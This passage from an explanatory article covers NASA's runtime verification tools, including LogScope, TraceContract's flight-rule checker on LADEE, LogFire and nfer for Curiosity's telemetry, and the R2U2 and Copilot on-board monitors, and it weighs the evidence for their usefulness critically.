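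The new language is more limited than the old one in at least one way. It treats all data as text and does not allow C++ code inside a rule, so it cannot directly require that CMD-0007 increase by one. Havelund suggests allowing C++ code as a possible extension, which would repeat what happened with Python at MSL.

Havelund compared the new LogScope with two of his internal languages, PyContract in Python and Daut in Scala. (This Daut is a Scala library, unlike the stand-alone Daut language in the 2014 benchmark.) The rule required the system to dispatch each command unless someone cancelled it first, then complete it without a failure and close it. Four of the eight results, in seconds, were:

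| Events | Commands open at once | LogScope (C++) | PyContract | Daut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 43.0 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 35.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 37.3 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

The C++ version of LogScope was the slowest on all eight logs, which surprised Havelund because C++ programs usually run much faster than Python ones. He thought this was probably because Python and Scala have built-in features for matching events against patterns, while he had to write his own in C++. He left the original Python version of LogScope out of the comparison because it was not competitive.

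These timings are poor evidence against external languages in general, partly because the logs were artificial. Havelund also notes that a tool could translate each specification into a specialised C++ program, which would avoid much of the work the current engine does for every event. A more practical problem is that the engine allocates memory as it runs, which embedded software normally avoids. Havelund describes the tool as a prototype that needs changes before it suits such systems.

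PyContract is close to the Python library that Barringer and colleagues wondered about in 2010. Each state is a Python class with a method that receives an event and returns the next state. In Havelund's example, the state that waits for a command to be dispatched takes four lines in LogScope and ten in PyContract. The extra lines would probably not bother a Python programmer, but someone new to programming would have to learn about classes and methods before writing a rule.

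*A Python Library for Trace Analysis* (2022) reports that a project used PyContract to analyse logs from Europa Clipper, NASA's mission to Jupiter's moon Europa. The spacecraft did not launch until October 2024, so the logs must date from its development on the ground. The abstract does not specify the type of telemetry or mention any faults found. The project shows that PyContract could handle a real mission's logs, but it is much weaker evidence of usefulness than the faults found in MSL's command and power modules.

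Havelund has continued to work with both internal and external languages. The programme of RV25, the 2025 runtime verification conference, includes a tutorial by him and Peled called "DSLs for Runtime Verification". A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small language for one task and can be internal or external. For a team like MSL's testers, a Python library now looks like the easier choice, because they already know Python and would not have to wait for a tool developer to add missing features. An external language makes more sense when the people who know the rules do not write software.

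## The record in mission operations

LogScope checked software still on the ground, while TraceContract later checked commands for a spacecraft in flight, the Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE). LADEE studied the Moon's thin atmosphere from orbit. It launched on September 7, 2013, and its operators deliberately crashed it into the Moon on April 18, 2014. NASA's Ames Research Center built the spacecraft and ran it from day to day. Havelund contributed from JPL, and Elif Kurklu at Ames wrote the monitors.

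### Flight rules for a lunar orbiter

LADEE's operators uploaded command sequences daily. On such missions, people or planning software draw up a list of activities, and a program called a command sequencer turns it into tens or hundreds of timed commands. Each sequence has to obey the mission's flight rules, which system engineers write in ordinary prose and keep in a spreadsheet or database, with a reason and a severity for each rule.

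Kurklu and Havelund (2020), in *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft*, describe a check that took place before upload:

1. An operator selected the rules to check and entered the state the spacecraft was expected to be in.
2. The checker loaded one TraceContract monitor for each rule.
3. It read each command as an event with a name, a time and parameters, and passed it to the monitors.
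4. It produced a report of the violations, so that operators could correct the sequence.

Checking a LADEE command sequence before it runs is an unusual use of runtime verification, which normally checks a record of a run. It worked because the sequence had no loops or conditional branches, so the list of commands was the only path through the program. Runtime verification usually misses faults in runs that nobody has observed, but this list was enough to check any rule about the commands alone. It was not enough for rules that also depend on the spacecraft's response. For example, one rule in the 2011 study by Barringer and colleagues prohibits powering on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C, which can't be checked from a list of commands because it contains no temperature readings.

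Earlier missions had used MATLAB, a language for numerical computing. Barringer and colleagues compare MATLAB with TraceContract on a rule against firing the main thrusters in "fine point mode", when the spacecraft must point precisely and steadily. The MATLAB program takes about 40 lines to step through the commands, remember the current mode, count violations and assemble a report, while the TraceContract version takes 11. Barringer and colleagues concede that the comparison is not quite fair, because much of the MATLAB code does counting and printing that TraceContract does automatically.

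The MATLAB program also seems to contain a mistake. Its loop starts at command 1 and continues while the position is less than the number of commands, so it never checks the last command. A sequence that ended with a forbidden thruster firing would pass. Someone writing a TraceContract rule cannot make this mistake, because the library supplies the loop.

Barringer and colleagues also had the larger aim of making rules easier to produce and verify, using a notation that system engineers could read. Under the old process, system engineers wrote a rule in prose, programmers translated it into code, and both groups then had to verify the result. On LADEE, Kurklu still translated the rules by hand. One of the biggest difficulties was finding out which command parameters the English text referred to, which a better notation does little to solve.

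### Waiting 300 seconds for an amplifier

One published rule requires operators to turn on a radio amplifier 300 seconds before the Ka-band modulator, which the spacecraft needs to transmit data. The amplifier takes that long to warm up. If operators break the rule, the mission could lose some of its data, though the engineers' severity rating implies that it would still meet its minimum goals.

The monitor has two states, here in simplified notation:

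- Off: if the amplifier turns on at time t, go to On(t). If the modulator turns on, report an error.
- On(t): if the amplifier turns off, go to Off. If the modulator turns on at time u and u − t ≤ 300, report an error.

Suppose a sequence turns the amplifier on at 0 seconds and the modulator on at 240 seconds. The first command puts the monitor in state On(0). At the second command, the monitor reports a violation because 240 − 0 is less than 300, while the sequence is still on the ground.

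The boundary is less satisfactory:

| Modulator turns on at | Prose rule | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | violation | violation |
| 300 seconds | allowed | violation |
| 301 seconds | allowed | allowed |

The code uses "less than or equal to" where the prose requires "less than", so it raises a false alarm when the gap is exactly 300 seconds, which an efficient planner would be likely to choose. The mistake would not allow an early transmission, but it shows that a formal rule can itself be wrong. Restrictions on mission data meant that Kurklu and Havelund could publish only generic patterns, so it is unclear whether the flown version had this flaw. Their pattern for a similar rule, on the delay between powering a device and activating it, handles the boundary correctly.

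Other rules are more open to interpretation. One prohibits sequences that depend on "command time granularity of less than one second". In 2011, Barringer and colleagues formalised this rule by requiring each command's deadline to come more than one second after its start. The monitor for the same rule in the 2020 paper checks that each command's time is a whole number of seconds. A command at 10.5 seconds with a deadline at 20 seconds would pass the first check but fail the second.

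The 2020 paper also contains a misspelling of the kind that LogScope's later version was designed to catch. In a rule that prevents operators from activating one feature while another is being disabled, one of the two cases checks for a command called "dispable x", so that case would never match. The misspelling may have been introduced when real command names were replaced with generic ones. Kurklu and Havelund report that coding errors were not an issue on the mission itself.

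### Seven months of checks

Kurklu programmed 37 flight rules, of which the mission actively used 31. The paper gives no reason for leaving out the other six. Some rules hardly involved time, including one that just applied a non-trivial mathematical formula to a command's parameters. None of the rules used TraceContract's temporal-logic operators or its database of facts. Speed was not a concern because the sequences were so short, and nobody reported a bug in the tool.

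*Rule-based analysis for talking to spacecraft*, a case study that the University of Manchester prepared for a national assessment of British research, reports that TraceContract processed over 250 command sequences during the seven months and identified safety issues in roughly half of them.

The evidence quoted for that share is one engineer's recollection. Asked how often the checker had found errors, the person responsible for LADEE's command sequencing wrote, "I would actually say it was often, perhaps every other command sequencing cycle." Manchester took the quotation from Kurklu and Havelund, who offer it only as some testimony to the tool's value. They do not count the sequences or the errors in their paper. The figure of 250 may come from a letter Havelund wrote to support the case study.

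The two accounts differ in that the engineer referred to cycles, and a cycle could include several sequences or several drafts of one sequence. The mission lasted 223 days, so 250 sequences is already more than one a day. The engineer also wrote about errors in general, while the Manchester account called them safety issues. At least one rule, about whole seconds, produced only a warning. The engineer's recollection supports the claim that the checker often found something to correct, but it is weak evidence for a rate of 50 percent and even weaker evidence for a rate of dangerous commands.

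The count doesn't distinguish a sequence with a badly timed radio command from one that could have damaged the spacecraft. Neither source gives the number of false alarms, such as a report about a gap of exactly 300 seconds, or the number of errors the checker missed. Neither compares the checker with MATLAB scripts or human reviewers, who might have caught many of the same mistakes. People might even have prepared sequences less carefully because they knew a program would check them.

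### Making Curiosity's telemetry readable

People on the ground have to go through telemetry streams that can contain millions of events to work out what the Curiosity rover did and whether it is healthy. According to the University of Manchester, NASA had used LogFire for this every day since 2014.

LogFire's rules derived higher-level events from the raw ones. One rule could, for example, combine the start and end of a radio session into a single fact representing the session, and another could combine several sessions into a larger activity. Visualisation software displayed the results, which engineers used to follow trends in the rover's subsystems and try to anticipate problems.

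This kind of use doesn't produce a pass or fail result, so there are no violations to count. Daily use over several years suggests that engineers found the output useful, but the published accounts do not identify a fault found because of it. Havelund was careful on this point in his letter to Manchester, writing that TraceContract and LogFire "have possibly made certain mission-critical operations easier to perform". A 2021 notice from the California Institute of Technology, which runs JPL for NASA, mentions that operations engineers can use LogFire to check that a rover performs the correct steps, but gives no mission results.

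### From events to intervals

*The Complexity of Data-Free Nfer* (Kauffman, Larsen and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that some users found general tools such as LogFire too wordy for this work. JPL researchers and colleagues in Canada therefore created nfer, a smaller language for inferring labelled periods of time. They designed it to help the operators of Curiosity and other spacecraft, according to the *nfer* project page of Critlab, a research group at Queen's University in Ontario.

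An nfer interval has a label, a start time and an end time, and it can carry data. An event is an interval that starts and ends at the same moment. Most rules create a new interval when two others are in a certain relation. For instance, the rule A ← B before C creates an A when a B ends before a C begins, and the A lasts from the start of B to the end of C.

The developers' main example is false warnings on Curiosity. The rover could label harmless events as warnings when higher-priority tasks delayed the thread that serviced the radio. Engineers had filtered these out with a Python script that was slow, error-prone and hard to maintain. Five nfer rules were enough to find the known harmless conditions and mark the warnings as OK.

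A simplified version with invented names needs three rules:

- BUSY ← TASK_START before TASK_END
- HARMLESS ← WARNING slice BUSY
- INVESTIGATE ← WARNING unless contain HARMLESS

"Slice" creates an interval from the time that two intervals share. "Unless contain" copies an interval only if it contains no interval with the other label. Suppose a task runs from 100 to 160 seconds, with warnings at 130 and 200. The first rule creates a BUSY interval from 100 to 160. The second marks the warning at 130 as harmless. Because the warning at 200 has no such mark, the third creates an INVESTIGATE interval there.

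If another task runs from 300 to 340, "before" also pairs the first start with the second end. The resulting BUSY interval from 100 to 340 would make the warning at 200 look harmless. nfer's minimality option prevents this by discarding any interval that contains a shorter one with the same label, which leaves only the two real BUSY intervals.

Even correctly written, these rules would mark the warning from a genuine radio fault between 100 and 160 seconds as harmless. The published account compares the five rules with the old script in length and ease of maintenance, but it does not report how many genuine warnings either one hid.

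Kauffman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a Python version of nfer ran more than 30 times faster than Siddhi, a tool that companies such as Uber and PayPal use to process streams of events. In another comparison, a task that needed 34 lines of TeSSLa, a language for monitoring streams of data, needed only four lines of nfer. Both comparisons used the kind of task nfer was built for, so they do not show that it is better in general.

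They prove that no algorithm can always determine whether an unrestricted set of nfer rules that use data will produce a given interval from a given log. If the rules don't use data, an algorithm can determine this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They also study whether any log could make the rules produce an interval. If none could, the rules probably contain a mistake, and an alarm that depends on that interval would never occur. For rules that contain no "unless" and no data, a tool can check this in polynomial time too.

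Writing nfer rules by hand still takes effort. *Mining Temporal Intervals from Real-time System Traces* (2017) introduces an algorithm that finds recurring intervals in logs, as a step towards learning the rules automatically. Its case studies include logs from Curiosity.

Evidence of operational use is thin after 2020. According to Manchester, a senior JPL scientist stated in September 2020 that LogFire had become a standard feature for future ground systems. This was a plan, and Manchester does not name a later mission that adopted it. Kauffman and colleagues write that NASA had used LogFire "for some time" and that systems like PyContract "are still in use", which leaves unclear whether anyone still runs LogFire. Critlab lists research on nfer up to a 2025 paper on displaying its intervals, but does not mention whether Curiosity's operators use it today.

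### Checks that come in time

Barringer and colleagues acknowledged from the beginning that checking stored logs "prevents an online reaction to detected errors". This hardly matters in ground tests, which are meant to find faults before launch, but a spacecraft in flight could be damaged or lost before its telemetry reaches an engineer.

LADEE's checker avoided the problem by checking commands before they were uploaded. This works for errors in the commands themselves, such as turning on the modulator too early, but not if a heater fails or the spacecraft is not in the state the operator entered. Preventing harm in those cases requires an onboard monitor.

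Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier report in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* that NASA's Lunar Gateway project surveyed the available tools and chose R2U2, an on-board monitor from Iowa State University. Gateway was to be a space station in lunar orbit, and its Vehicle System Manager was to be the first software to use R2U2. The project wanted a monitor that was independent of the flight software, did not interfere with it and could run within fixed limits on memory and time. In June 2022, Kempa and colleagues were still turning R2U2 from a research tool into software fit for flight. The choice shows that a NASA team saw a need for on-board monitoring, but it is not evidence that R2U2 has run in space.

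An on-board monitor is also one more program that can fail. Copilot, a NASA tool, generates monitors in the programming language C from short specifications. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a companion program that proves that the C code matches the specification. It first proves that the code and the specification start in corresponding states. It then proves that if their states correspond before a step, and they receive the same input, they raise the same alarms and their states still correspond afterwards. The two therefore raise the same alarms at every step, however long the monitor runs.

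While testing CopilotVerifier, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the specification gave it as 0. They also used the verifier on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they occurred, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. CopilotVerifier's proof assumes that the C compiler is correct, and it covers only the step from specification to code. If someone mistakenly wrote "less than or equal to 300" in the specification, CopilotVerifier would still confirm that the C code matched it.

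Reacting to faults automatically on board can also be dangerous. LADEE had simple logic that could put the spacecraft into safe mode if a reading crossed a threshold. For critical operations such as entering lunar orbit, the team turned this reaction off and had the software only report faults, because safe mode would have taken the spacecraft out of the configuration it needed.

### What has kept autonomous spacecraft safe

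In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), Steve Chien, who works on artificial intelligence at JPL, reviews how missions have gained trust in software that makes decisions in space. The systems he covers range from the Remote Agent, which flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, to a planner for the Perseverance rover. In every case, most of the effort went into testing and informal methods, such as design reviews and reading code. Formal methods were mostly limited to static analysers, which search a program's text for likely errors without running it.

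There were notable exceptions. Before the Remote Agent flew, a model checker found several concurrency bugs, which are errors in how parts of a program interact when they run at the same time. Engineers on MSL used the same model checker on critical code and generated other code automatically from higher-level specifications. Chien does not mention LogScope in his account of MSL. He may have counted it as testing, since he defines formal methods as techniques intended to prove properties of software.

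The Autonomous Sciencecraft, which ran on the Earth Observing One satellite from 2004 to 2017, is an example of the informal side. A safety review covered more than 80 ways in which incorrect operations could harm the satellite. Flight rules could then be enforced at several levels, including operating procedures, the planner, the flight software and the hardware. A check before upload, like LADEE's, can be one of the levels in such a system.

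Chien gives four reasons why formal methods have not done more: specifications take effort to write, things like geometry and resources are hard to represent, the search is large, and experts are needed. Runtime verification largely avoids the search problem because it examines a single trace. An internal language such as TraceContract makes representation easier by letting a rule call ordinary code. Writing specifications still takes effort and expertise. On LADEE, someone who knew Scala had to work out what each English rule meant before it could be checked.
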